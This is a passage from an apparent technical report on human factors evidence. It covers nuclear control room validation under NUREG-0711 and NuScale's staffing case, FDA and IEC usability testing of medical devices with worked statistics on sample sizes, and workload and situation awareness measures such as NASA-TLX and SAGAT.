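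The second figure is EUROCONTROL's estimate that late corrections cost up to 100 times more. According to EGHD's summary, a problem that costs €1 to fix at the design stage could cost up to €60 during development and €100 once the system is in service. But the 1999 EUROCONTROL paper that EGHD quotes gives a cost of 1.5 to 6 times the design-stage cost during development, and 60 to 100 times only after delivery. The €1 problem would therefore cost at most €6 to fix during development, not €60.

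EGHD does not say which projects these multipliers came from, so it is safer to treat them as a rule of thumb than a measurement. Algarín cites a much lower range, 3 to 10 times, for correcting errors after Milestone B, though the starting point is different. Late changes plausibly cost more, since moving a button on a drawing is cheaper than replacing it on 5,000 radios. But the multiplier will depend on the change, and some problems found late need only a one-line software fix.

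EGHD also mentions savings of $268 million from $12 million of human factors work on the Apache Longbow helicopter. It found no similar reviews for civil air traffic management. None of these figures comes from comparing comparable projects with and without human factors work.

Algarín's study comes closest to such a comparison. She counted words related to human systems integration in 546 documents from 16 major US weapons programmes, then tested whether the words predicted cost overruns, delays or performance problems. The US Army's human systems integration office was the study's main supporter.

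The results were weak and mixed. Programmes whose documents used more words about staffing and training were less likely to run late. They were also less likely to exceed their budgets on two measures of cost, but more likely to on a third. The word list included "management", "performance" and "operational", which could appear in defence documents unrelated to human factors. The model for delays identified only 5 of the 146 documents linked to a delay, and guessing "no delay" every time would have been right slightly more often. Algarín acknowledges that her models had little predictive power but still sees a trend worth investigating. A better study would measure the human factors work itself, such as how many user trials each programme ran before Milestone B, and compare programmes of similar size and difficulty.

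## Reviewing and validating nuclear control rooms

A defence ministry can write human factors requirements into a contract because it is the buyer, while a nuclear regulator can withhold a plant's licence until the applicant shows that people will be able to operate the plant safely. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) examines both the control room and how the company designed it. It also expects trained crews to work through realistic accidents on a simulator of the complete design, a test called integrated system validation.

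### Why the NRC reviews the design process

On 28 March 1979, cooling water escaped from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania through a relief valve that had stuck open. The operators thought the valve had closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but the light only tracked the electrical signal to the valve. The emergency cooling system started automatically, but the operators misread the situation and turned it down, and part of the core melted.

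US regulations now require new designs to show in the control room whether relief valves are open or closed. They also require the control room to reflect "state-of-the-art human factors principles". The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (2012), better known as NUREG-0711, gives the criteria NRC staff use to check this. It is guidance, not law. It treats a principle as state of the art if practitioners currently accept it and either a peer-reviewed standard or good evidence supports it.

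Often there is no finished control room to inspect. The NRC published the first edition in 1994 for companies that wanted it to certify a standard design, possibly years before anyone built the plant or decided what the screens would look like. In these cases the NRC can base its safety finding on a plan for the remaining human factors work. The plan has to be detailed enough for different engineers to follow it and get consistent results, and the certificate comes with inspections and tests to confirm that the company has done the work.

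*Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model (NUREG-0711) Revision 3* (O'Hara, Higgins and Fleger, 2012) explains that the regulator has most confidence in a design if a qualified team produced it, suitable analyses informed it, and thorough tests followed. The tests matter most because a good process can still lead to a poor product, as has happened in defence contracts.

### The twelve elements

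NUREG-0711 divides the review into 12 elements in four phases. For most elements, the applicant submits either an implementation plan, which describes the method, or a results summary report, which describes the findings. An applicant that starts with a plan submits the results later.

| Element | What the applicant submits | What the reviewer checks |
|---|---|---|
| **Planning and analysis** | | |
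| Programme management | A plan only | Does the team have the skills and authority to do the work? |
| Operating experience review | Problems at similar plants, and how the new design avoids them | Did the applicant interview people who run such plants? |
| Function analysis and allocation | The functions that keep the plant safe, and who or what performs each | Are there good reasons for each choice between people and automation? |
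| Task analysis | Tasks, with the time, information and controls each one needs | Does it cover emergencies and failures of automation? |
| Staffing and qualifications | Numbers of staff and their qualifications | Do they follow from the task analysis? |
| Important human actions | A list, and the method of choosing them | Does the list match the plant's risk and accident analyses? |
| **Design** | | |
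| Human-system interface design | A style guide, the displays and controls, and early test results | Did the designers turn the task analysis into a usable control room? |
| Procedures | The procedures, in another part of the application | Are they accurate and easy to follow? |
| Training | The programme, in another part of the application | Does it teach what the jobs require? |
| **Verification and validation** | | |
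| Verification and validation | Detailed test methods and scenarios, then results | Can crews run the plant safely with the complete design? |
| **Implementation and operation** | | |
| Design implementation | A comparison of the finished plant with the tested design | Do they match, and has the applicant dealt with every open issue? |
| Human performance monitoring | A plan only | Would it detect a decline before safety suffers? |

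Function allocation determines how much the plant will depend on people. If a plant has to respond within seconds of a pump stopping, the designers should probably automate the response, because operators are unlikely to notice and act that fast. The NRC also tells reviewers to look at all of a person's duties together, because giving an operator one more system to watch may be sensible each time but eventually leave them with too many.

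The applicant also keeps an issue log throughout the project. Each entry has to be detailed enough for an outsider to understand how the applicant resolved the issue, a standard that SESAR's conflict tools report did not always meet. Monitoring begins when the plant first loads fuel. The owner can use routine simulator training to check that crews still perform the important actions in time, and the NRC does not expect the owner to repeat the whole validation.

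### Which human actions are important

An applicant identifies important human actions in two ways. One is to search the accident analyses for every human action they rely on, including what operators would do in place of a digital control system if a common fault disabled it. All of these actions count as important, however unlikely the accident.

The other is to use the plant's probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often combinations of failures would damage the core. Suppose the estimate for a plant is 2 core-damage accidents per million years. Ten times in a million years, a pipe would burst and a pump would fail, and the crew could prevent core damage only by starting a backup pump. If they fail one time in 20, their failures account for 0.5 of the 2 accidents, or a quarter of the risk. If they always failed, all 10 events would damage the core, and the total would rise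 from 2 to 11.5. The new total divided by the old, 5.75, is the action's "risk achievement worth". The action is clearly important both by its share of the risk and by its risk achievement worth.

Having both measures is useful because the first depends heavily on the human error probability, which analysts estimate with methods such as HEART. If they had optimistically assumed that the crew fails only one time in 1,000, the crew's failures would make up less than 1% of the risk, and the action might look trivial. The second measure would still show that the action matters, because the total risk would rise more than sevenfold if the crew always failed.

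For each important action, the applicant compares the time available with the time required. The time available comes from an analysis of how the plant would behave in the accident. Suppose the crew has 30 minutes to start the backup pump before the core overheats. The time required comes from adding up the steps, including the thinking:

| Step | Minutes | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and acknowledge the alarms | 1 | Trial on a mock-up |
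| Work out what has happened and choose a procedure | 7 | Panel of experienced operators |
| Follow the procedure as far as the pump | 5 | Walk-through of the draft procedure |
| Send someone to open a valve by hand | 8 | Records from a similar plant |
| Start the pump and confirm the flow | 2 | Trial on a mock-up |
| **Total** | **23** | |

The applicant then adds a margin and justifies it. A 4-minute margin brings the total to 27 minutes, and the action appears feasible. The NRC requires the sequence to use only alarms, displays and controls that would still work in the accident. If the night shift has nobody free to open the valve, the estimate must include the time to call someone in. If that took six minutes, the total would rise to 33, and the plant would need a different solution, such as a motor on the valve.

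The 7 minutes for diagnosis is probably the weakest figure, since it relies on people guessing how long they would take to understand a confusing situation. If one crew in ten took 15 minutes, those crews would need 31 minutes in total and would finish too late. The right margin therefore depends on how much crews differ, which the applicant may not know until several crews have tried the task in a simulator.

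### How integrated system validation works

Before the validation, the applicant checks on paper that the control room provides everything in the task analysis and follows the style guide. It should fix any significant problems at this stage. Otherwise the crews will spend an expensive week in the simulator finding basic problems, such as a missing gauge.

**Scenarios.** Nobody can test every situation, so the applicant tests a sample. The sample has to include normal operation, equipment failures and accidents, all the important human actions, and conditions that make work harder, such as a sudden rush of alarms after a quiet period. Some scenarios should not fit any procedure neatly. The NRC's example is a leaking steam generator tube when the radiation monitors that would normally reveal the leak have failed. The crew sees only slight changes in pressure and water level, which could have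 other causes.

The applicant should not fill the sample of scenarios with textbook accidents, scenarios that are easy to set up, or ones that everybody expects to go well. It has to write the scenarios out in full, including what a colleague will say if the crew telephones. The NRC will not accept a plan to work out the details later.

**Crews.** The participants should be like the people who will run the plant, so licensed operators are suitable and the company's engineers are not. The applicant should not choose its best crews, or anyone who took part in earlier tests or belongs to the design organisation. It trains the crews until their performance is stable, but not on the test scenarios. The people running the validation may work for the same company as the designers if they have never worked on the design. They also need training, because an examiner can give away the answer through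 body language, such as leaning forward at the right moment.

With so few crews, assigning scenarios at random could easily give one crew most of the hard ones. The applicant should instead balance the scenarios across crews and vary their order.

The simulator should look, sound and respond like the real control room. It should include controls that the scenarios don't need, because a crew in the real room would have to find the right switch among all the others. If information takes four seconds to reach the screen in the plant, it should take four seconds in the simulator. For work outside the control room, the test should allow for tasks such as putting on protective clothing.

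A pass/fail measure determines whether the design is acceptable, while a diagnostic measure helps explain the result. In the backup pump scenario, a suitable pass/fail measure would be whether the crew starts the pump within 30 minutes. Diagnostic measures might include the time spent searching for the right display and the crew's ratings of their workload. If a crew takes 34 minutes, these diagnostic measures may show whether the cause was the display, the procedure or too few people.

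The applicant chooses the criteria, which can come from an engineering requirement, the performance of an earlier system, or expert judgement. The applicant also decides which measures are pass/fail and which are diagnostic. A poor result on a diagnostic measure would not fail the design, so a reviewer should look carefully at any important measure classed that way.

### Ranking and closing discrepancies

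A problem that emerges from these checks is called a human engineering discrepancy. The NRC sorts them by consequence. The examples here are illustrations:

| Possible consequence | What the applicant should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety could fall below an acceptable level, or a crew failed a pass/fail measure | Correct it | The crew starts the pump too late because another window hides the alarm |
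| A less severe effect on safety | Correct it, or justify leaving it | Two pumps have similar labels, and a crew picks the wrong one but notices at once |
| An effect on the plant's output or the staff's efficiency | Correct it | Operators need six screens to complete a routine log |

The applicant can leave other discrepancies uncorrected if it records why. It must also consider them together, because three small faults on the same display may be dangerous in combination, and one wrong label may be a sign of others.

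After correcting a problem, the applicant should normally repeat the kind of check that found it. If a crew started the pump too late in the simulator, a crew should try the new display in the simulator. An engineer's opinion that the alarm is now easier to see would be much weaker evidence.

### NuScale's 12 reactors and one control room

NuScale, an American company, designed a plant with one control room for up to 12 small reactors. US staffing rules did not cover more than two reactors per control room and required a licensed operator at the controls of each fuelled reactor, which could have meant 12 people. In 2015 NuScale proposed six licensed operators in total. The NRC describes the shift as a manager, a supervisor, a technical advisor and three reactor operators.

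NuScale first tested whether six people were enough. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reports that over two weeks in August 2016, two crews each completed three demanding scenarios, which included simultaneous emergencies on several reactors. NRC staff watched for one week and saw the crews complete every task. In one scenario, a reactor's power rose unexpectedly, and the operators noticed within seconds of the change appearing on their screens.

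The full validation came later, with three crews and 12 scenarios, according to a NuScale presentation (2020). No NuScale plant was running, so the company had no experienced operators to recruit. Instead, it hired people and trained them much like a class of licence candidates. The NRC reviewed the scenarios and the test plan beforehand, when NuScale could still correct any weaknesses.

The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering*, a chapter of its final evaluation of NuScale's design, reports that testing took seven weeks, of which NRC staff observed two. The accident analyses relied on no human actions, and the risk assessment identified only two important ones. Trained operators could complete both within the assumed times. NuScale recorded some discrepancies, but the NRC staff saw none that led operators into significant errors or had direct safety consequences. The staff concluded that the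 control room and the six-person shift were acceptable.

NuScale then asked for a smaller crew and ran another round of simulator tests to support the request. In May 2021, the NRC approved a minimum of three licensed operators for up to 12 reactors (NuScale, 2021). A plant owner would still need exemptions from the staffing rules to use the plan.

The smaller crew has no shift technical advisor, an engineer who helps the crew diagnose accidents. Because of Three Mile Island, the NRC had required every plant to have one by January 1980. The post was meant to last only until operators had better training and procedures, but the NRC continued to support it afterwards. Dropping it may be justified in a plant that needs so little from its operators, but doing so removes someone whose job was to take a fresh look when the crew had misunderstood the plant.

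### What a few crews can show

If each of NuScale's three crews ran all 12 scenarios once, there were 36 runs. Even 36 successes would be compatible with a true failure rate of about one in 12, and runs by the same crew are not fully independent. The validation is good evidence that people can perform the two important actions in time, but it could not confirm an error rate of one in a hundred or show how a crew would respond after two quiet years of night shifts.

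The case for generalising has to rest on more than the number of runs. *Integrated System Validation* (O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues, 1997) bases it on four kinds of validity: whether the simulator represents the plant, whether the measures represent performance, whether the test design is sound, and whether the data support the statistical conclusion. NuScale's simulator and scenarios could do well on the first three while the data still gave only weak support for the statistical conclusion. Applicants also have to state the limits of their tests. For example, shutting down a simulated reactor costs no money, so crews in a simulator feel no conflict between safety and production, a limit that the NRC mentions.

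Boring and Lau (2015), in *Verification and Validation of Digitally Upgraded Control Rooms*, argue that the nuclear industry concentrates too much on this final test. They recommend evaluating the design with operators from early on and combining the results with expert reviews and checks against standards. They suggest using a safety case to bring the evidence together. NUREG-0711 already recommends early tests, but covers them in about two pages and reserves the word "validation" for the final test. Boring and Lau were writing for owners who replace old control panels a few at a time and may never have a single finished design to validate.

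Boring and Lau are right that early tests are valuable, and combining evidence helps when the methods have different weaknesses. For example, an expert review might find a misleading label that three crews happened not to use. But an error in the simulator could affect all ten tests run on it, and success with an early prototype is weaker evidence about the final version. The safety case would have to explain why each result still applies. Boring and Lau acknowledge that current methods may not be as conclusive as regulation requires.

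Outsiders cannot easily judge how well these validations work in general. *Approaches to performance based evaluations of control rooms in the nuclear domain*, a review of case studies, relies on public papers because companies keep their validation plans and results confidential. Readers can therefore learn a lot about methods but much less about how often crews fail.

### The UK approach and smaller reviews

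In the UK, the Office for Nuclear Regulation judges a nuclear site's safety case against its safety assessment principles. The human factors principles cover much of the same ground as NUREG-0711, including task analysis, displays, procedures, competence and staffing. Under these principles, designers should also minimise the plant's dependence on human action and justify how they divide safety actions between people and equipment. The main difference is that a British company has to support its claims about people within the safety case, whereas an American applicant mostly shows that its programme meets the NRC's criteria. The tests may be very similar, since a UK document from the reactor supplier GE Vernova uses the American terms for integrated system validation and human engineering discrepancies.

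The NRC already adjusts the depth of its reviews. A new plant will probably need all 12 elements, while a change to one panel may need only a few. Part 53, an NRC licensing framework for reactors of any technology, extends this approach. The documents for *10 CFR Part 53, Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* include guidance on screening out human factors activities that a particular review does not need. The guidance covers the risk of leaving an activity out and the balance between tests during design and tests at the end. The activities are largely those of NUREG-0711.

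Although the human factors design for NuScale's newer reactor, the US460, was not yet complete, the NRC found that the way NuScale was designing the control room gave reasonable assurance that the final version would comply. The NRC's *Topical Reports for the NuScale US460 Standard Design Approval* also lists the three-operator staffing plan among the approved reports.

A smaller review makes sense for a reactor that can stay safe for a long time without operator action. A short list of credited actions means that the plant needs little from its operators, but it doesn't measure how much harm they could do by acting on a mistaken belief. At Three Mile Island, for example, the emergency cooling started automatically, and the crew then turned it down.

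## Testing medical devices with representative users

Nuclear operators train repeatedly on a simulator of one control room. A nurse may get an hour's training on a new infusion pump, which delivers drugs through a tube into a vein, and a patient using one at home may get less. The manufacturer can't choose or supervise these users, so if mistakes could cause serious harm, regulators expect it to watch similar people use the finished device before it goes on sale. This final test is called a summative evaluation.

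The test looks for use errors, which are things a user does or fails to do that produce a result the manufacturer did not intend or the user did not expect. The term deliberately differs from "user error" because the cause may be the device, the task or the room.

### The usability engineering file

The main international standard is IEC 62366-1, published by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) as *Medical devices* (2015). It sets out a process of "usability engineering", which it treats as another name for human factors engineering. An amendment dealt with 22 reported issues but left the process essentially the same, according to IEC's *Medical devices* (2020).

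The manufacturer keeps the results in a usability engineering file, which it builds up in roughly this order. The pump examples are illustrations.

| Part of the file | What it records | Infusion pump example |
|---|---|---|
| Use specification | Medical purpose, patients, users, setting, and how the device works | Nurses give drugs to adults on busy wards, day and night |
| User interface characteristics | Displays, controls, alarms and instructions that affect safety, and the errors they could lead to | A nurse could select "purge" at the wrong moment |
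| Known use problems | Complaints, recalls and incident reports about similar devices | Nurses found the menus on an older pump confusing |
| Hazard-related use scenarios | Sequences of tasks that could lead to harm | A nurse purges air from the tube while it is still attached to the patient |
| Formative evaluations | Trials during design, to find weaknesses | Six nurses try a mock-up, and the designers reword a menu |
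| Summative evaluation | The final test of the finished design | 15 nurses use the pump in a simulated ward |
| Residual risk | The risk that remains, and why it is acceptable | A distracted nurse might still purge too early |

Before the evaluations, the manufacturer also specifies the interface, plans the tests, and selects the scenarios for the final one.

The file is closely tied to ISO 14971, the standard for managing all of a device's risks, including electrical faults and infection. The manufacturer identifies possible use errors in its ISO 14971 risk analysis, then chooses controls in the standard's order of preference: a safer design first, then protective measures such as guards and alerts, and finally information such as warnings and training. The summative evaluation provides evidence that the controls work. The manufacturer then weighs any remaining risk against the device's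 medical benefits as part of the overall risk assessment.

Under the standard, a device's usability is presumed acceptable for safety if the manufacturer has followed the process, unless there is objective evidence to the contrary, which may come from use after sale. The presumption is generous because an assessor checks compliance by inspecting the file. A safety case would also need an argument connecting the records in that file to the claim that nurses will use the pump safely.

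### Choosing tasks by severity

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concentrates on critical tasks. Its *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) defines these as tasks that would or could cause serious harm if a user did them incorrectly or not at all. Harm includes compromised medical care, so a delay in treatment can count as harm.

Likelihood plays no part in choosing what to test. FDA explains that the probability of a use error is very hard to determine, and that manufacturers can't anticipate many errors until they watch people use the device. Under this rule, a team would include in the test the missed conflict that EUROCONTROL's scoring ranked below three annoying clicks, however rare they thought it was.

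The Johner Institute, a medical device consultancy, notes that critical tasks largely correspond to IEC's hazard-related use scenarios. IEC's term is somewhat broader because it includes scenarios that could cause less serious harm.

### Who takes part, and under what conditions

FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users, and more for some devices. Two groups are distinct if they do different tasks or if their characteristics would probably affect how they use the device. Testing a pump for use by nurses, patients at home and maintenance technicians would therefore require at least 45 people. Patients should have a realistic range of limitations. Diabetes can damage eyesight and the nerves in the fingers, for example, so a test of a glucose meter on healthy students would miss the people most likely to struggle with it. The manufacturer's employees should not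 take part, except in rare cases where they are the only users.

Test conditions should be realistic enough for the results to apply to actual use. If nurses will use a pump in dim light with other alarms sounding, the test should include both. Participants should receive the same training as real users, then wait before the test, because people forget. An hour may be enough for some devices, while others need a day or more. The instructions should be available, but nobody should tell participants to read them. Participants also should not think aloud during the test, because this changes how people work, though it is useful in early trials.

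The manufacturer defines success for each task before watching participants attempt it. It also records close calls, where someone makes a dangerous mistake but recovers in time. It asks neutral questions about things that are hard to observe, such as whether users understand a warning about oxygen. Afterwards, it interviews participants about every error and difficulty.

These interviews help to find the root cause, the part of the interface or the situation that led to the error. In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, users enter a patient's weight in pounds into a device that accepts only kilograms. A 70 kg patient weighs 154 pounds, so a dose based on the figure entered would be 2.2 times the correct dose. FDA's suggested root cause is that users could not tell which unit to enter. This gives the designers something to fix, which blaming a careless user would not.

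### An infusion pump from scenario to redesign

Purging an infusion set pushes fluid through the tube to clear air. If the tube is still attached to the patient, they may receive an uncontrolled dose. In a test, an alarm might therefore signal air in the tube while the nurse is looking after two other patients. To succeed, the nurse has to disconnect the patient before starting the purge.

In FDA's hypothetical version of this test, three participants start the purge first. Observers can see the error but not why it happened. In the interviews, the three say that the purge options on the screen confused them. Two others, who did the task correctly, mention the same confusion, and all five suggest improvements.

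The manufacturer redesigns the screen and tests again. This time nobody makes the error or reports confusion, and no new problems appear.

Without the interviews, the manufacturer might have concluded that nurses forget to disconnect patients, and added a reminder to the training instead of fixing the misleading screen. The two participants who succeeded also show that the problem was more widespread than the error count suggested.

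A stronger control would be a pump that cannot purge while the tube is attached to a patient, if the designers could find a reliable way to detect the attachment. FDA's table of hypothetical test results includes a similar case, in which users connect fresh and used dialysis fluid to the wrong ports because the connectors are identical. One proposed fix is to make the connectors physically different, so the wrong connection is impossible. It is the only design change in the table for which FDA does not call for another user test.

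### What 15 users can show

If a problem affects a proportion *p* of users, the chance that a test with 15 people reveals it at least once is:

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁵

If a problem affects 20% of users, each participant has an 80% chance of avoiding it. The chance that all 15 participants avoid it is 0.8¹⁵, or 3.5%, so the test will probably reveal it.

| Users affected | Chance that at least one of 15 has the problem |
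|---|---|
| 20% | 96.5% |
| 10% | 79.4% |
| 5% | 53.7% |
| 1% | 14.0% |

A test with 15 people is therefore likely to reveal common problems but likely to miss rare ones. The formula also assumes that every user is equally likely to have the problem. This is rarely true, so recruiting the right people can matter more than recruiting a few extra. Suppose a button causes trouble for 40% of people with reduced feeling in their fingers and for nobody else. If half of all users have reduced feeling, the problem affects 20% of users, and the formula gives a 96.5% chance of seeing it in a test with 15 participants. But if only 3 of the 15 have reduced feeling, the chance falls to 78%, and if none do, it falls to zero.

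FDA bases its minimum on a 2003 experiment by Faulkner, who tested 60 people on a piece of software and then drew smaller samples from the results. Samples of 15 found on average 97% of the problems that the full test had uncovered, and 90% at worst, while samples of 5 found as few as 55%. Increasing the sample from 15 to 30 raised the average by only two percentage points. This is reasonable support for 15 as a practical minimum, though it comes from one piece of software. The percentages also exclude any problem that the full test missed. A problem that affects one user in 200 has a 74% chance of never appearing among 60 people.

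A device can pass a test with no errors and still have a high error rate. If all 15 participants succeed, the manufacturer can rule out only error rates above about 18% at the usual 95% confidence level, because at that rate all 15 would still succeed about 5% of the time. To show that the rate is below 1%, the manufacturer would need 299 participants with no failures, or 473 with one failure. Even a 1% rate could be too high, because a hospital that purges 200 tubes a day would expect two errors daily.

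If the pump was tested with 15 participants both before and after its redesign, the three errors in the first test suggest an error rate of about 20%. At that rate, a second test without errors would have had only a 3.5% chance of happening if the redesign had changed nothing. But the true rate could have been 10%, with some bad luck in the first test, and then a second test without errors would happen about one time in five even with no improvement. The second set of interviews revealed no confusion, which helps because it suggests that the cause of the errors is gone.

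FDA describes the test as primarily qualitative. It is meant to identify which part of the interface causes trouble, and why, so that the manufacturer can improve it. FDA does not use it to measure how often an error occurs or to check that frequency against a numerical limit. The field radio in the defence example could pass its trial with 3 failures among 40 signallers, but in a medical device test the manufacturer has to explain even a single serious error and fix the cause if it reasonably can.

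This suits the small samples that manufacturers can afford, and one participant is enough to reveal a bad label. But a successful summative evaluation cannot provide a human error probability. If a safety case requires nurses to fail less than once in 1,000 purges, the manufacturer would have to support that figure with other evidence or add a control that does not depend on the nurse.

### Evidence that FDA will not accept

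A manufacturer that finds a serious problem in its final test is under pressure to explain it away, because a redesign can delay the launch by months. FDA's guidance rules out several of the easier explanations.

Suppose the pump manufacturer responds to the three purge errors by printing a bold warning in the manual. FDA will not accept this without new test data showing that the warning reduces the risk to an acceptable level. The same applies to a promise of extra training. The manufacturer also cannot put off fixing the screen until the next version if a design change could reduce the errors now.

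Serious errors can remain only if the manufacturer shows that it isn't possible or practical to reduce them further and that the device's benefits outweigh the risk. In one of the FDA's examples, several people skipped the disinfectant wipe before pricking a finger for a glucose test. They had read the warning and understood the risk of infection, but said "that's just not how I do it." The FDA considers the remaining risk acceptable because changing the interface again would probably not help and the meter is valuable.

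That seems sensible for a finger prick, but the reasoning could be abused. IEC 62366-1 excludes "abnormal use", meaning deliberate departures from normal use that the manufacturer could not reasonably do more to prevent through the interface. If several people in a small test skip a step, many customers will probably do the same, even if the manufacturer calls it abnormal. Under the standard, manufacturers should still consider other ways to control the risk.

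Manufacturers can also attribute an error to the test itself. For instance, a participant might not check an expiry date because they did not expect to be given expired parts in a test. FDA accepts such explanations, but if there are many, the test was probably too artificial and the manufacturer may have to repeat it. FDA encourages manufacturers to submit a draft test plan, which lets them find out before the test if the training or the choice of users is wrong.

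### The guidance in force in 2026

FDA revised its main guidance in August 2026, and the final version is now *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026). Research Collective, a human factors consultancy, reports that FDA updated the definitions, shortened the documentation section and removed the old report outline. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) concludes that the core expectations are unchanged, including those for critical tasks and for testing with each distinct group of users. The guidance is not legally binding, so a manufacturer can use another approach that satisfies the law.

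A companion document covers what to send to FDA. In *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information in Medical* (2026), Lenz, a regulatory specialist at a law firm, writes that it had not always been clear which devices needed human factors testing as part of a submission. FDA issued the final guidance on 29 May 2026 and put it into effect on 1 August. FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a briefing for manufacturers, describes three categories:

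| Category | When it applies | What the manufacturer submits | FDA's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A change leaves the interface, users, uses, setting, training and labels as they were | A conclusion and a short summary | Software gets better at detecting lesions in the gut, with the same screen |
| 2 | There are no new or affected critical tasks, or there is good reason not to submit a new test | The reasons, with supporting detail | An implanted infusion pump gets a larger reservoir |
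| 3 | FDA needs to see a new validation test | A full report, including a use-related risk analysis and the test results | The same pump gets a colour touchscreen for programming it |

A new device with critical tasks can still fall into category 2. FDA's example is a simple blood lancet that closely resembles products already on sale. The decision depends on the history of the interface, its complexity and whether the existing controls are adequate. FDA says manufacturers have the most discretion here. The category determines only what manufacturers send to FDA, and they still have to manage the risk and keep their own records.

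*Guidance on applying human factors and usability engineering to medical devices* (2021), from Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, builds on IEC 62366-1 and is intended to be consistent with the FDA's approach. Manufacturers do not have to follow the standard, but by law they must reduce the risk of use error as far as possible.

Guidance for AI devices is less settled. Part 3 of IEC's *Medical devices*, which will cover usability engineering for devices that use AI and machine learning, was still a committee draft in September 2026. FDA has separate guidance on AI-enabled devices, and manufacturers should check its current status before planning a submission.

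The lesion software in category 1 shows why AI may need more attention. FDA asks about changes to things such as the screen, users and setting, and an improved algorithm may change none of these. But if the new version also raises three times as many false alarms, doctors might start to ignore it, as controllers might with the amber alert. FDA's table of hypothetical test results includes a user who ignores a real overheating warning for the same reason. A manufacturer that updates an algorithm should check whether the change could affect how people respond to the output and, if so, run a new user test.

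## Measuring workload, situation awareness and trust

Suppose a controller misses an amber conflict alert in a simulator. She may have been too busy to see it, she may not have understood which aircraft it referred to, or she may have stopped trusting the alerts after a run of false alarms. To find out which, researchers often measure workload, situation awareness and trust as well as counting the misses. These measures are useful, but researchers can easily rely on them too much, as many early SESAR projects did with workload.

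### Workload

The best-known workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. Hart and Staveland, in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, started with 10 factors that might affect how hard a task feels. People rated these factors in 16 experiments ranging from simple laboratory tasks to aircraft simulations. The final questionnaire has six scales.

A participant rates each scale, usually from 0 to 100. The participant also goes through all 15 possible pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that matters more to their own idea of workload. The number of times they pick a scale becomes its weight. A controller's answers after a busy hour with the amber alert might look like this:

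| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand (time pressure) | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Performance (0 is perfect, 100 is failure) | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Frustration | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| **Total** | | **15** | **960** |

Her overall score is 960 ÷ 15 = 64. Many researchers skip the weights and average the six ratings, which gives 48 for the same controller and the same hour. A reviewer should check which version a project used before comparing its scores with another project's.

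Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, surveyed 550 studies and found 29 that compared the two versions. The simpler version was sometimes more sensitive to changes in the task, sometimes less sensitive, and sometimes equally sensitive. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) favours the full version because it gives more insight and the burden on participants is reasonable. The separate ratings are often more useful to a designer than the total. In this example, they are a reason to look at time pressure and mental demand before frustration.

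Participants normally complete NASA-TLX after the task, so it can miss a short peak in workload. Air traffic simulations often use Instantaneous Self-Assessment (ISA) instead, in which controllers rate their workload from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high) every few minutes while they work. The ratings show when workload rose, although giving them slightly interrupts the task.

A reviewer should also check what controllers were asked. In *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope via PID-LASSO* (2026), a pop-up labelled ISA appeared every minute, but it asked controllers "are you satisfied about how you are managing the traffic?" A controller can be very satisfied with her work even when she is close to her limit.

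Researchers can also measure workload by giving people a secondary task, such as pressing a button whenever a lamp comes on. If a controller takes half a second to respond in light traffic and two seconds in heavy traffic, she probably has less attention to spare then. This measure depends less on her opinion than a questionnaire does. But the extra task adds to the workload that the researchers want to measure, and some people will neglect the traffic to keep up with the lamp.

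Physiological measures avoid the need for questions. Researchers can record heart rate, blinking, pupil size or, with electrodes on the scalp, the brain's electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). But the same signal can have several causes. For example, people tend to blink less when their workload rises and more when they are tired, so a steady blink rate could mean that workload and tiredness are both unchanged or that both have increased.

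The recordings also need a lot of cleaning. *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope via PID-LASSO* began with 20 professional controllers and dropped three because of corrupted data. On average, about 20% of the remaining EEG data contained interference, such as muscle activity, which the researchers replaced with synthetic values. That may be reasonable for studying general patterns, but it gives only weak evidence that a particular controller was coping at a particular moment.

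### Does any score mean overload?

Hart thought in 2006 that researchers were still a long way from a useful NASA-TLX "redline", a score above which a person has too much to do, that would work across different tasks. People judge a task partly by comparison with what they have just been doing, and some never use the ends of the scale, so a score of 64 might be normal for one controller and a sign of overload for another.

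Researchers set thresholds for convenience. *A Cognitive Predictive Model of Air Traffic Controller's Mental States* (Cañas, López de Frutos and colleagues, 2026) treats an ISA rating of 4 or 5 as high workload. This is a sensible way to sort answers, but it doesn't establish that controllers start making dangerous mistakes at 4.

A project could look for its own limit by increasing the traffic in a simulator until controllers begin to miss conflicts, then checking the ratings they gave just before. If most had reached 4, a rating of 4 would be a useful warning for those controllers using that system. The limit would still be based on the missed conflicts, and the project would have to check it again after changing the display or the staffing.

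Low workload scores do not guarantee safety either. A controller with little to do may stop paying attention. Hart also notes that monitoring work can look easy but feel very hard, because staying alert through boredom takes effort.

A workload score is therefore good evidence for a comparison. If the same controllers handle the same traffic with two displays and report lower workload with one, that display probably makes the job easier. The score is much weaker evidence that workload is acceptable, and it cannot provide a human error probability.

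### Situation awareness

The amber alert is meant to improve controllers' situation awareness, which is their grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. There are three common ways to measure it.

In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), researchers freeze the simulation at an unexpected moment, blank the screens and ask the controllers questions such as "Which aircraft are amber?", "Which of those have you already dealt with?" and "Which two will come too close next?" They mark the answers against the simulator's record. If controllers get 60% right with the old display and 80% with the new one, the new display probably gives them a better picture of the traffic.

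The obvious objection to SAGAT is that it tests memory. A controller may not remember an aircraft's altitude because she can look it up in half a second, and blanking the screen makes her sensible reliance on the display look like ignorance. Freezing the simulation also interrupts the work.

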